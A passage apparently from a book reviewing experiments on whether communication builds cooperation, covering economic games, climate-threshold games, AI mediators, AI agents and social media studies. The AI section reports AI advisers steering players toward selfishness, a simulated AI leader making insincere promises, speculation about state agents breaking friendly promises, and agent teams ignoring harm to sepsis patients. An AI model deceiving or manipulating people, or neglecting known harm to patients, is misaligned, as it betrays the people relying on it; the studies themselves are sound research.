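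The tables in *Supplementary Information for Institutions and Cooperation* show almost equal effects for communication and sanctions. If half the players would cooperate without either, the estimates imply that about 63% would cooperate with communication and 61% with sanctions. These figures come from comparing studies that differ in many ways besides whether players could talk, so Balliet's direct comparisons are a better guide to how much talking can increase cooperation.

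Across these studies, talk helped more where the players' interests conflicted more sharply. The theory implies the opposite, because promises are easiest to keep when interests nearly coincide. Conflict is measured by dividing what each player gains if everyone cooperates rather than nobody by the gap between the best and worst payoffs in the game. This ratio is close to 1 when interests nearly coincide, and it is 0.4 in the previous section's prisoner's dilemma between two states, where the payoffs were 5, 4, 2 and 0. The estimates imply that talk raises cooperation from 50% to 67% when the ratio is 0.2, but only to 58% when it is 0.8.

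Perhaps players whose interests are close tend to cooperate anyway, so talk can add less. The pattern is also less certain than it looks, because some experiments use a computer or an imaginary partner, and chance could explain the pattern when only games between real people are counted. Still, these data give no evidence that talk stops working in a true dilemma.

### Why a conversation changes people's choices

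*The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) examines why talking increases cooperation. At the University of Amsterdam, 334 people played a prisoner's dilemma once, in pairs. If both cooperated, each earned €8, and if neither did, each earned €4. If only one cooperated, that player got nothing and the other got €12. A player therefore earned €4 more by not cooperating, whatever the partner did.

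Every pair met, so that everyone would expect to face the other person. In the baseline condition the two met in silence for ten seconds after choosing, and in the silent condition, before choosing. In the restricted condition they could talk for two minutes beforehand but couldn't say anything that either choice could make a lie, which ruled out promises. In the last condition they could say anything.

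In the baseline, 21% of players cooperated. A silent meeting beforehand raised this only slightly, so seeing the person they might harm had little effect by itself. Conversation without promises raised cooperation to 43%, and free conversation raised it to 77%. Most players who could talk freely promised to cooperate, and most who promised kept their word, although breaking it would have earned them €4 more.

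A promise may commit a speaker who dislikes lying, and it may help the listener judge what sort of person the speaker is. To separate these effects, He and colleagues asked players before and after the meeting how likely their partner was to cooperate. From the answers, the researchers attribute about 74% of the 56-point rise to recognising the partner's type and 26% to commitment. They didn't pay players for accurate predictions, so the split is less reliable than the cooperation rates. But the players could to some extent tell who would cooperate.

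Recognition matters because many people are conditional cooperators, who cooperate if they expect the other person to. Farrell and Rabin noted that such players treat a prisoner's dilemma as a coordination game, so they only need to be confident enough that their partner will cooperate. Two minutes of talk can often give them that confidence. Talk also affected people whom a separate test had classed as selfish. They cooperated much less than the others in the baseline, but the difference shrank or disappeared in the other conditions.

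This finding supports the Earl of Carlisle's hope that a full explanation would calm a rival, but it depends on one person judging another's honesty. A president who correctly judges a rival leader to be honest has learned little about that leader's successor or the generals who run the weapons programme. Unlike the students in Amsterdam, governments can also choose their most reassuring negotiator.

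### Meeting in person and talking online

If talking helps people cooperate mainly by letting them recognise a partner's type, text should be a poor substitute for meeting, and early experiments found that it was. *Facebook-to-Facebook* (Abatayo, Lynham and Sherstyuk, 2015) describes a 1996 experiment by Rocco and Warglien in which electronic messages increased cooperation far less than meeting did. Most people typed over one another instead of reading and replying. Experiments after 2000 found a smaller gap. Brosig and colleagues found in 2003 that groups on a video link did as well as groups in a room, and both contributed everything they had until the last few rounds. Bochet and colleagues reported in 2006 that an anonymous chat room worked almost as well as meeting.

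Abatayo, Lynham and Sherstyuk then ran their own comparison with American students. In one game, four players each divided ten tokens between themselves and a common fund. Every token in the fund paid half a token to each member, so a player who contributed one lost half a token, while the group as a whole received two. After ten rounds, the players joined new groups. Before playing ten more rounds, some groups talked around a table for ten minutes, some used a Facebook group that showed names and photographs, and some used an anonymous text chat. A control group browsed the web instead. Other students played a trust game, in which one player could send up to $10 to another, the experimenter tripled the amount sent, and the receiver decided how much to return.

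The students said much more in person, but the online groups cooperated and trusted each other just as much. In all three settings, trust was higher after conversations in which students stuck to discussing the game or used more positive emotion words. Abatayo and colleagues suggest that young adults have learned to read one another online as well as they do in person. That is plausible, but every participant had a Facebook account, so the experiment could not compare them with less practised people.

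Another explanation is that the chance to reply matters more than the medium. *Supplementary Information for Institutions and Cooperation* found more cooperation in games with two-way communication, while one-way messages appeared to do no better than silence, though that estimate is imprecise. If some of the written messages in Balliet's older studies allowed no reply, that would explain part of the gap between his two figures. This explanation would also mean that the telephone helps cooperation more than radio does. The internet carries both kinds of communication. The successful online groups used it for a private conversation among four people who knew they were about to depend on each other, whereas much of what people read online comes from strangers they will never deal with.

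### Pledges to avoid a disaster

Unlike cooperation in these games, cooperation on technology risks aims to prevent a loss rather than share a gain. Economists and psychologists have studied climate negotiations using games in which players pay into a fund to prevent a loss. If the total falls short of a threshold, everyone risks losing heavily.

Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, put 240 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of six. Each student began with €40 and could contribute €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds. If a group's contributions reached €120, its members kept their remaining money. Otherwise, the group had a 50% chance of losing all of that money. After every round, players saw each person's contribution but not their identity.

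A computer made the choices for the first three rounds. In half the groups it took €2 a round from everyone, so each player reached round four with €34. If everyone then paid €2 in each of the remaining seven rounds, each player would keep €20 for certain. If nobody paid, each would have an even chance of keeping €34, worth €17 on average. Paying was therefore worth only €3 more on average than giving up, and only if the others paid too. A player who expects the others to fall short should stop paying, which makes this a coordination game.

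In the other groups, the computer took €4 from three players in each of the first three rounds and nothing from the rest, so the poor entered round four with €28 and the rich with €40. Equal payments from then on would leave the rich with €26 and the poor with €14. The poor could also expect €14 if nobody paid, so they had no financial reason to take part unless the rich paid more. If the rich paid €20 each and the poor €8, all six would end with €20.

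Half the groups with equal wealth and half the groups with unequal wealth could make pledges. Before round four and again after round seven, every player in these groups announced how much they intended to pay, and everyone knew the pledges were not binding. With equal wealth, 5 of 10 groups reached the target without pledges and 7 of 10 with them. With unequal wealth, pledges raised the number from 2 to 6.

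The samples were small. Across both kinds of group, successes rose from 7 of 20 without pledges to 13 of 20 with them, but chance alone would produce a rise that large about 6% of the time. Still, the players' behaviour suggests that the pledges had an effect. In the second round of pledges, groups in the unequal condition promised an average of €32.60 and then paid €31.80, while those in the equal condition promised €29.60 and paid €30. The closer players kept to their pledges, the more likely their group was to succeed.

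Early payments by the rich also mattered. In round four they paid an average of €3.17 in groups that went on to succeed and €2.06 in groups that failed. By the end of successful games, rich and poor had each paid about €20. In failed games, the poor had paid €18.17 and the rich €12.83. In a survey afterwards, 90% of the poor but only 62% of the rich agreed that the rich should have paid more. So players who all wanted to avoid the disaster still disagreed about how to divide the cost fairly, which is consistent with Farrell and Rabin's argument about competing proposals. Tavoni and colleagues warn against applying the result directly to climate policy, partly because their players knew exactly where the danger began.

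### When nobody knows where the danger begins

That knowledge matters a great deal. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), 400 students played a different disaster game in groups of ten. Each player had €11 to spend on chips and a separate €20 that was at risk. A player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, whoever bought it. If the group bought too few chips, every member lost €15. Before the single round of play, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own.

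Suppose the group knows it needs 150 chips. If everyone buys ten cheap chips and five expensive ones, each spends €6 and the group is safe. A player who buys one fewer expensive chip saves €1 but loses €15 in the disaster. Nobody wants to cheat, so the players only need to agree on who buys what, and talking works well for that.

Uncertainty about the threshold turns a coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma. If the threshold is equally likely to be any number from 100 to 200, each additional chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to each player (1% of €15), and the chip's ordinary return of €0.05 brings the total to €0.20. An expensive chip costs its buyer €1, so a player who cares only about money won't buy it. But the other nine players also gain €0.20 each, which makes the chip worth €2 to the group. If all ten bought every chip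 they could, each would finish with €30, compared with €16 if nobody bought any.

Of the 20 groups that knew the threshold, 18 avoided disaster, but none of the 20 groups that didn't know it succeeded. Some groups were also unsure how large the loss would be, but this made little difference.

Players in such games can agree about the danger and have nearly the same goal, yet still fail to act together. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, note a common pattern across these experiments. When the threshold is known, groups pledge and pay about what they propose. When it is uncertain, players pledge less than the group's target requires and then pay less than they pledged.

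The same arithmetic predicts how narrow the uncertainty must be before cooperation recovers. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a range of w chips, one more chip returns about €15/w + €0.05 to its buyer. This exceeds the €1 price only if w is less than about 16. In Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, ten groups played at each of several levels of uncertainty, with these results:

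| Where the threshold could lie | Return to the buyer of a €1 chip | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | Over €15 for the last chip needed | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 |

The result of 4 of 10 partly reflects an unlucky draw. Averaged over every threshold the computer might have drawn, those groups had a 75% chance of safety. This closely fits a theory that had seemed to underrate the effect of talk. Players in every condition could discuss a target, but success depended on whether the payoffs gave them a reason to keep their word.

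The previous section suggested that agreement about danger could turn a technology race into a coordination game, but these results suggest that the agreement would have to be precise. It wasn't enough for the players to know that disaster was certain below 100 chips and impossible at 200. Most technology risks resemble this uncertain condition, or something worse. Nobody knows how capable an AI system must be, or how many laboratories must work with a dangerous pathogen, before disaster follows, and experts don't even agree on the range. Optimists can fairly reply that research that locates a danger might do more for cooperation than any amount of diplomacy, and that easy communication helps such research spread.

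### Warnings that arrive midway

Scientists may learn more about a threshold as the world approaches it. Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether such a late warning could rescue cooperation. They recruited 240 people from a university campus in Western Australia to play a ten-round game in groups of six, with $40 for each player. A group lost 90% of its remaining money if its total payments fell short of a threshold. Players made proposals and pledges before rounds one and six and saw one another's payments throughout. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, and others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Two further sets of groups started with the wide range and learned unexpectedly before round six that it had narrowed, to $84–156 for one set and $108–132 for the other.

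The average chance of avoiding disaster was 90% with a known threshold and 42% with an unknown one. With an unknown threshold, it was 38% after the vaguer warning and 61% after the precise one. The increase from 42% to 61% could be due to chance, since each condition had only ten groups, but groups given the precise warning did pay significantly more in the second half than groups given no warning. Even without a warning, groups did far better than those in Barrett and Dannenberg's game, which failed completely. Repeated play may help because players can see whether others are keeping their word, but the two games also differ in other ways.

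Even the groups with the precise warning took a large risk. A total of $132, or an average of $22 a player, would have made them safe. Most groups aimed for about $120, or $20 a player, which left an even chance of disaster. Only 2 of the 10 groups paid enough to be certain of avoiding it. A specific number seems to have served as a target in itself, even though everyone knew that the total needed might be higher.

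In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell then tested how groups respond to bad news. They had 750 people play online in groups of five, with 25 groups in each condition. When the players knew from the start that they needed 100 tokens, half of what they had between them, every group succeeded. When they knew that they needed 150, or three quarters, only 64% did. Exact, shared knowledge of the danger was therefore not always enough when avoiding it took more of the group's tokens.

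Other groups began with a threshold between 50 and 150 tokens and learned halfway through that it was between 135 and 165, or between 145 and 155. They revised their pledges and paid much more, but only 28% and 36% of them, respectively, reached 150. Groups that had faced a range of 100 to 200 from the start did about as well, at 28%. The rules explain part of the failure. Five players could add at most 100 tokens in the last five rounds, so a group that had paid in fewer than 50 by halftime could no longer reach 150. Real delays can have the same effect, for instance when a warning about a technology comes after several countries have built it.

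In this experiment, players' halfway pledges predicted what their group eventually paid, but their opening pledges did not. This result favours regular contact over a single founding agreement, as does Aumann and Hart's work on long conversations.

### Talk and punishment

Real agreements usually combine talk with some threat against cheats. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) studied this combination in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*. Most experiments change one feature of a game and hold the rest fixed, so they can't show how the features interact. This one varied 14 features at once, including group size (2 to 20), the number of rounds (1 to 30) and whether players could use a chat window. The 7,100 participants played under 360 sets of rules. Each set without punishment had a matching set in which players could pay to reduce someone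 else's earnings.

Punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had. But punishing costs both the punisher and the punished money, and on average it left groups slightly poorer. The experimenters scored a group's earnings at 0 if nobody contributed and 1 if everyone contributed everything. In a second wave of games, run to check the first, punishment cut the score from 0.72 to 0.40 under the worst rules and raised it from 0.63 to 0.81 under the best.

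Whether the players could talk was the best single predictor of whether punishment would help, and it also influenced how a longer game affected punishment. One likely reason is that players who can talk can explain what a penalty is for, while an unexplained penalty may look like spite and invite revenge. This suggests that communication can be useful to rival states even without friendship or trust. For example, a government that imposes sanctions over a forbidden weapons programme can at least make clear what would end them.

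### Talk inside rival groups

In all these experiments, the people who talked were the people who needed to cooperate, but communication may also strengthen one side against another. Cason, Sheremeta and Zhang tested this in *Communication and Efficiency in Competitive Coordination Games* (2012). Two groups competed for a prize by spending effort they couldn't get back. Each group was only as strong as its least active member, so members had to coordinate to compete with the other group.

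When members of competing groups could talk only within their own group, they coordinated better, competed more aggressively and earned less than players who couldn't talk at all. When they could also talk with the other group, the competition became less destructive and earnings rose. Better teamwork can make everyone poorer. Suppose two groups compete for a prize worth 100, and each group's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If each spends 10, the odds are even and together they keep 80. If talk helps each group raise its spending to 30, the odds are still even but together they keep only 40.

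An arms race has much the same structure. Easier communication inside a country helps its laboratories, firms and ministries work together, which may speed up the race unless communication between rivals also improves. Talk between rivals can also harm outsiders. Abatayo, Lynham and Sherstyuk point out that when competing firms can talk, they may raise prices at their customers' expense.

*Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut et al., 2003) pooled experiments that compared groups with individuals, mostly in prisoner's dilemmas, and found that groups generally competed with each other more than individuals did. Governments are groups, so experiments on pairs of students in Amsterdam probably overstate how well two governments would cooperate.

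### From students to governments

Most of the participants were students playing for small sums. Using students may not be a serious problem, because Jin and colleagues found no difference in cooperation between student and non-student samples. They also found that cooperation didn't depend on whether the game paid anything. But no ethical experiment can show how people behave when they could lose their country by making a mistake. A player in Amsterdam who trusted the wrong partner lost the €4 that mutual defection would have guaranteed, and someone willing to take that risk might reasonably refuse to stake national defence on a stranger's promise.

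Players in these games also have advantages that governments lack. In the disaster games with repeated rounds, a screen showed every player's payment after each round, so verification was free and perfect. Nobody doubted the experimenter's account of what would happen if the group fell short. Each player decided alone, with no parliament to persuade and no army or industry that stood to lose from the agreement.

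Governments have some advantages that the players lacked. They can negotiate for years, employ specialist negotiators and trade concessions on one subject for concessions on another, whereas He's players had two minutes and a single choice. No experiment has measured the net effect of the differences between governments and players.

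## Experiments with AI agents and AI mediators

AI can change what people say to each other, while the telegraph and the telephone only carried it. Language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text, now translate, summarise and mediate between people. AI agents, which use such models to run code, book appointments or negotiate for someone, increasingly deal with other people's agents. Experiments on mediators mostly test whether contact leads to shared beliefs and goals, while those on agents test joint action.

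### The Habermas Machine

The best-known AI mediator is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that agreement emerges when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it on 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom, usually in groups of five.

Each member of the group first writes a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many statements of the group's common ground, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. The system treats these predictions as votes in a ranked-choice election and shows the group the most successful drafts. The members rank these drafts and write criticisms of the winner. The system uses the criticisms to produce revised drafts for a final vote. The members never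 talk to one another. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a later essay on the system, the simulated election contributed most to producing statements that groups endorsed.

In 75 groups of six, one member acted as the mediator, with some training and a bonus for each statement the group preferred. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. These mediators were amateurs and didn't receive a round of criticism, so the result doesn't show that the machine would beat a professional.

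Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average. When one member of a group of five joins the majority, the gap grows by 40 points, for example from 20 to 60 when a three-to-two split becomes four to one. The average gain is therefore equivalent to one person changing sides in every five discussions. In the first of three sets of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

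In another 75 groups, people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and agreement did not change. This is evidence against the idea that exposure to other people's views is enough to produce agreement, although reading a stranger's paragraph involves much less exchange than a conversation. Views also converged in the discussions where participants preferred the human mediator's statement. The method may therefore matter more than the AI, whose main advantage is that it drafts statements in seconds, while people took several minutes.

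A virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to represent the British population, also used the system. Support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%, and support for easier asylum rules rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. Disputes between rival states probably resemble Brexit more than prison policy, because the positions in them are older and more closely tied to people's loyalties.

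A statement that everyone endorses may also settle very little. Tessler and colleagues accept that people may endorse a statement because they think the process was fair, even if they still disagree. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reviews critics of the system and concludes that endorsement alone is a poor measure of deliberation, since people must also be able to trace and contest how the system represents them. Outside judges did find the system's statements clearer and more informative than the human mediators', so it did not win approval merely by being vague. But nobody in the experiment had to do what the statement said, and arms agreements usually run into trouble over compliance.

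### From opinions to disputes

Later experiments are closer to real negotiation. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) compared language models with novice human mediators and concluded that AI can calm a dispute and help the parties find trades that benefit both. Participants divided 100 points among the issues according to how much they cared about each, and earned more for winning what they valued most. When they stated their priorities again afterwards, the two rankings matched only moderately (a correlation of 0.58). A mediator that finds the best trade for people's stated priorities may therefore be relying on priorities that will change.

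*Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) applies a computer method to the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. A possible agreement has eight clauses, such as a freeze on settlements or Jerusalem as a joint capital, and each can be accepted or replaced by the status quo. That makes 256 packages, far too many for negotiators to compare easily by hand. The preliminary tests used survey answers and material from language models, so they can help find a deal that ordinary people might accept, but not one that leaders would sign or armed groups would respect. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) tested AI that prepares people for mediation. Its two studies, with 38 and 22 participants, used a quarrel between roommates and measured only participants' attitudes straight after the session.

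Even a very fast mediator has to wait for people to read and write. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies human attention as the remaining limit and proposes AI representatives that deliberate for their users. This would make communication even easier, but the representatives might reach an agreement that their users have never thought about.

### Polis in Taiwan

Polis, an online tool that predates modern language models, has had more influence on policy than any of these systems. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) describes how it works. An organiser supplies short statements on a topic, and participants answer each with "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can also add their own statements for others to vote on. The software maps participants so that those who vote alike appear close together, divides them into two to five groups, and shows where the groups agree.

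Participants on Polis can't reply to one another. The only way to answer a statement is to write another that people might support, whereas Drexler wanted readers to attach objections directly to a faulty claim. *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (MIT Technology Review, 2018) reports that Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, argued that the lack of replies gives trolls much less to do.

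In 2015 vTaiwan, a consultation process that volunteer programmers built with the government, used Polis to discuss the ride-hailing company Uber. Moats and Tseng count 1,737 participants, 196 comments and 47,539 votes in *Sorting a Public?*. The map showed one group in favour of Uber and another, about twice as large, against it. To win votes from the other side, members of both groups began to write about matters such as passenger safety and insurance. Almost everyone eventually approved seven statements, including one that private passenger vehicles should be registered. Tang took these statements into talks with Uber and the taxi drivers. According to Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber*, the government agreed in May 2016 to ratify the points of consensus, and new regulations followed similar lines.

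In this case, agreement led to action because the government was willing to turn it into rules. In another case, about 450 people ended a long deadlock over online alcohol sales within weeks, and the government sent parliament a bill based on their proposals. A new administration then withdrew all pending bills, including this one, which never became law. An opposition legislator who had helped create vTaiwan called it "a tiger without teeth" because the government didn't have to follow its results.

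Polis's design also affects the picture of opinion it gives. Moats and Tseng point out that the Uber participants formed one broad spectrum, which the software split in two. Participants cast about 27 votes each on average, or one for every seven comments, so "almost universal approval" refers to the people who voted on a statement, not all participants. Gelauff, who analysed 119 Polis conversations, found that the reported groups can't be reproduced from the votes alone and advises organisers to do their own analysis.

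Taiwan has used the process for a question closer to technology risk. At a vTaiwan workshop on AI regulation in December 2024, participants discussed the five statements that had most divided people on Polis. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports that the discussion reduced polarisation, though by different amounts for different statements. The workshop took place within one country, so participants did not have to overcome any rivalry between states.

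### AI advisers in a disaster game

An AI adviser tries to influence what each person does, regardless of what the group has agreed. Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026), in *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, tested such advisers on 1,283 people in a game much like those about climate disasters. In each of five rounds, five players received ten tokens each and chose how many to contribute. If their contributions totaled at least 30, they kept the tokens they had left. Otherwise, they had an 80% chance of losing them.

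The players could not talk to one another. In some groups, each player made a provisional choice and then chatted with an AI assistant for at least 30 seconds before finalising it. Some assistants had instructions to encourage larger contributions and others to encourage smaller ones. Half of each kind also tailored their arguments to how much the player seemed to care about other people.

| What players received | Rounds out of five in which the group reached the target |
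|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.75 |
| A fixed message urging cooperation | 3.76 |
| Cooperative AI | 4.29 |
| Cooperative AI, tailored | 4.20 |
| Selfish AI | 2.54 |
| Selfish AI, tailored | 2.04 |

The benefit of the cooperative assistants faded after the first round, while the harm from the selfish ones lasted throughout. Møller and colleagues conclude that selfishness may be easier to entrench than cooperation, but their design exaggerates the difference. Groups without advice already reached the target 75% of the time, so they had more room to get worse than to get better. The selfish assistants also typically suggested cutting a contribution by two or three tokens, while the cooperative ones suggested adding one. Still, the experiment shows that someone could use cheap, private conversations to break up a cooperating group.

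### Playing against an AI

In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, most of them against OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Each player earned 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if neither did. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the other player earned 0. After every round there was an 80% chance of another.

A player who breaks an agreement gains 7 points immediately. If the partner then stops cooperating for good, the player loses 13 points in each later round, or 52 over the four more rounds expected on average. Keeping an agreement therefore earns more points if the partner will punish a breach, which makes this a coordination problem that talk should help to solve. People cooperated in 49% of rounds without talk and in 84% when they could chat with the AI once before each game. Chatting before every round raised this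 only to 85%.

People who chatted every round with another person cooperated about 8 percentage points less than those who chatted with the AI, though this gap was no longer clear in the last games. The most common strategy against a human was to copy the partner's last move, while the most common against the AI was to cooperate whatever happened, although cooperation broke down in so few games that the strategies are hard to tell apart. Participants almost always kept their promises to cooperate, but carried out their threats to punish only about half the time.

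The AI started by cooperating in at least 90% of games and seldom defected first, so people had good reason to trust it. A rival government could instruct its agent to make the same friendly promises and break them when it mattered most. People who have learned to cooperate unconditionally with AI would be easy to exploit.

### AI agents as all the players

Researchers can also have AI play every part, which is cheap and lets them vary the players' personalities. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments*, Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen (2025) simulated Port of Mars, a game in which five settlers divide their time between maintaining a shared base and earning points for themselves. Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash played all five, with instructions that made some competitive and others altruistic. The base survived in 81% of games when the settlers could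 hold a planning meeting each round, compared with 71% when they could not.

Some of the talk was insincere. One competitive leader told the others that "the Port's health comes first" and then planned to contribute as little as possible. Yet groups survived more often under self-interested leaders than under altruistic ones, perhaps because the self-interested leaders persuaded others to do more, while the altruists were already giving nearly all they could.

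These results come from a language model, and it is unclear how far they apply to people. Slumbers and colleagues could run only two of the four tests they considered necessary for treating the simulated players as stand-ins for humans. In one comparison, people with individualist and communal outlooks spent about the same on the base, while simulated individualists spent roughly half as much as simulated communitarians. The model seems to have exaggerated the differences between its characters. It would be even riskier to use it to predict how China or the United States would behave in a crisis.

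Studies of agents doing practical work don't need this comparison with people, because they are about the agents' own behaviour. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) created 77 scenarios in which several users wanted a share of something limited, such as a computing budget or a clinic's appointments. In some runs one agent served all the users, and in others each user had a separate agent, with or without a way for the agents to exchange messages.

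Separate agents did worse than a single agent in all four settings. In the setting with a shared computing budget, a single agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30% with messages and 7% without, so communication helped a lot but did not close the gap. In the clinic setting, where agents could already read shared notes, Opus 5 teams had a success rate of 81% without direct messages and 70% with them.

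Some of the failures occurred because agents saw messages too late, which more talk would not have fixed. When agents placed a group order, the agent placing it had nearly always been sent one user's special request, but had seen the message in time in only 47–67% of cases. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed attempts and blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 teams honoured the request 73% of the time, compared with 46% in reruns without the block.

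Agents can also fail when they all work for the same user. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked single agents and teams of nine to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep costs below a limit that made this impossible, so they had to choose between safety and money. Averaged over five Claude models, the share of cases caught was 24 percentage points higher with software built by a single agent than with software built by a team.

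The main reason was diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams tested the complete system less often, and when they noticed that it would harm patients, they were more likely to ignore this or treat it as someone else's job. A group chat raised the share of cases caught by about 12 percentage points, but this could be due to chance. Naming one agent as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's work, raised it by 26 points, and adding a written safety specification brought the gain to 32. In a second task, building a news recommender, combining the safety lead and specification again worked best, but diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap.

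A firm that runs teams of agents can use these findings directly, because it can appoint a safety lead and make the other agents accept the lead's decisions. No one can do this for rival states, and few governments would let a foreign inspector rewrite their laboratories' software. A lead may not always need such power, because Claude teams in the computing-budget scenarios improved even when the lead could only give advice. But those agents had no reason to distrust the lead, whereas a government can ignore an international adviser it suspects of favouring its rival.

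## Experiments on social media users

Social media users mostly read posts by friends, strangers and public figures, in an order that software chooses. They seldom have to make decisions together, as players in laboratory games do. If this looser contact leads to shared beliefs, as the first step of the claim holds, users' beliefs should grow further apart when they leave a platform and closer together when they see more posts by their opponents. Researchers have tested both predictions by randomly assigning users to leave a platform or to see different posts. Most of these experiments took place in the United States and measured how much Democrats and Republicans disagree (issue polarisation) and dislike each other (affective polarisation).

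### Leaving Facebook

Before the American midterm elections of 2018, the economist Hunt Allcott and three colleagues recruited 2,897 Facebook users and paid a random group of them to deactivate their accounts for about a month. They published this early experiment in 2020 as *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*. Issue polarisation fell by 0.10 standard deviations among those who left, according to *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024). Affective polarisation fell by 0.06, which could be due to chance. People agreed slightly more after a month with less contact, the opposite of what optimists would expect.

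The 2024 study repeated the test on a much larger scale before the 2020 presidential election, with help from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. It covered 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers paid 27% of them $150 each to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 each to stay off for only the first week, so the comparison measures the effect of the other five weeks. They found no statistically detectable change in either kind of polarisation. For issue polarisation, they could rule out an effect larger than 0.04 standard deviations in either direction, so the 2018 result did not recur. Allcott and colleagues suggest the results may have differed because a presidential campaign reaches people through so many other sources that leaving one platform makes little difference, or because the two studies asked about different issues. The earlier result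 may also have been partly due to chance.

People who left Facebook were worse at telling real news events from invented ones, by about 0.10 standard deviations. They seemed slightly better at recognising false stories that were circulating, such as the claim that millions of fraudulent ballots had been cast, but this result was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. Facebook therefore seems to spread accurate news and perhaps some false beliefs.

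People who left Facebook also participated less in politics, mainly because they posted less about it and signed fewer online petitions. Their turnout at the election did not change. Like the telegraph for the Young Turks, Facebook seems to help people act on goals they already have, at least when the action is as easy as signing a petition.

### Quitting in divided countries

Unlike the United States, Bosnia and Herzegovina has had a civil war within living memory. In *Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting*, Asimovic, Nagler and colleagues (2021) asked a random group of Bosnian users to leave Facebook for a week in July 2019. They chose the week when the country commemorates the Srebrenica genocide because arguments about the war intensify then. They predicted that people who missed those arguments would think better of other ethnic groups.

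Among the 353 people who finished the study, those who left Facebook instead scored 0.24 standard deviations lower on an index of regard for other groups, which included warmth towards them and willingness to cooperate with them. The people who left also knew less about the news, as in the 2018 American experiment.

Asimovic and colleagues think the explanation is what people did instead of using Facebook. After leaving, people most often reported spending more time with friends and family. In a town where nearly everyone belongs to one ethnic group, this could mean hearing only that group's memories of the war for a week, whereas Facebook might have shown them a few outside views. When the researchers divided participants by the ethnic mix of their towns, they found that leaving Facebook lowered people's regard for other groups only in the more uniform towns.

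This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers had not planned the comparison between towns in advance, and more people dropped out after learning that they would have to leave Facebook than after learning that they could stay. *Replicating the Effects of Facebook Deactivation in an Ethnically Polarized Setting* (Ašimović, Nagler and Tucker, 2023) used the same design in Cyprus and found no overall effect on attitudes. The difference by offline surroundings reappeared, but only among the participants from 2021. A French experiment, *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, found that leaving Facebook had essentially no effect on people's feelings about rival parties, or about fellow citizens of North African and other African backgrounds.

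There is no good evidence that Facebook generally reconciles ethnic groups or generally sets them against each other. The Bosnian study shows why the effect may differ from place to place, since even a divisive platform can be less one-sided than the user's own town. *Testing the Causal Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe* describes a plan to examine such differences by having people in 23 countries cut their social media use for two weeks.

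### Contact with the other side

The Bosnian explanation draws on the contact hypothesis, which the American psychologist Gordon Allport set out in 1954. Allport argued that meeting members of another group reduces prejudice when the groups have equal status in the situation, share a goal and cooperate to reach it, and when authorities or institutions support the contact. Asimovic and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 515 studies in which contact was generally associated with less prejudice. Allport's four conditions made this more likely but weren't strictly necessary.

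Online contact often meets the condition of equal status, because signs of wealth and rank are harder to see on a screen, but it less often meets the other conditions. Two strangers arguing under a news story have no common task, and nobody with authority over both of them is encouraging the exchange. Some psychologists have arranged online meetings that meet the conditions, with a joint assignment and a moderator, but ordinary social media use is very different. The students who cooperated so well in Abatayo, Lynham and Sherstyuk's Facebook groups also had a shared task and money at stake.

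Christopher Bail and colleagues published the best-known test of unstructured exposure in 2018. They recruited well over a thousand American Twitter users and paid a randomly chosen group of them to follow an automated account for a month. The account reposted messages from politicians, commentators and organisations from the opposing political side. Republicans who followed a liberal account became more conservative, while Democrats who followed a conservative account became slightly more liberal, though chance could explain the Democrats' shift.

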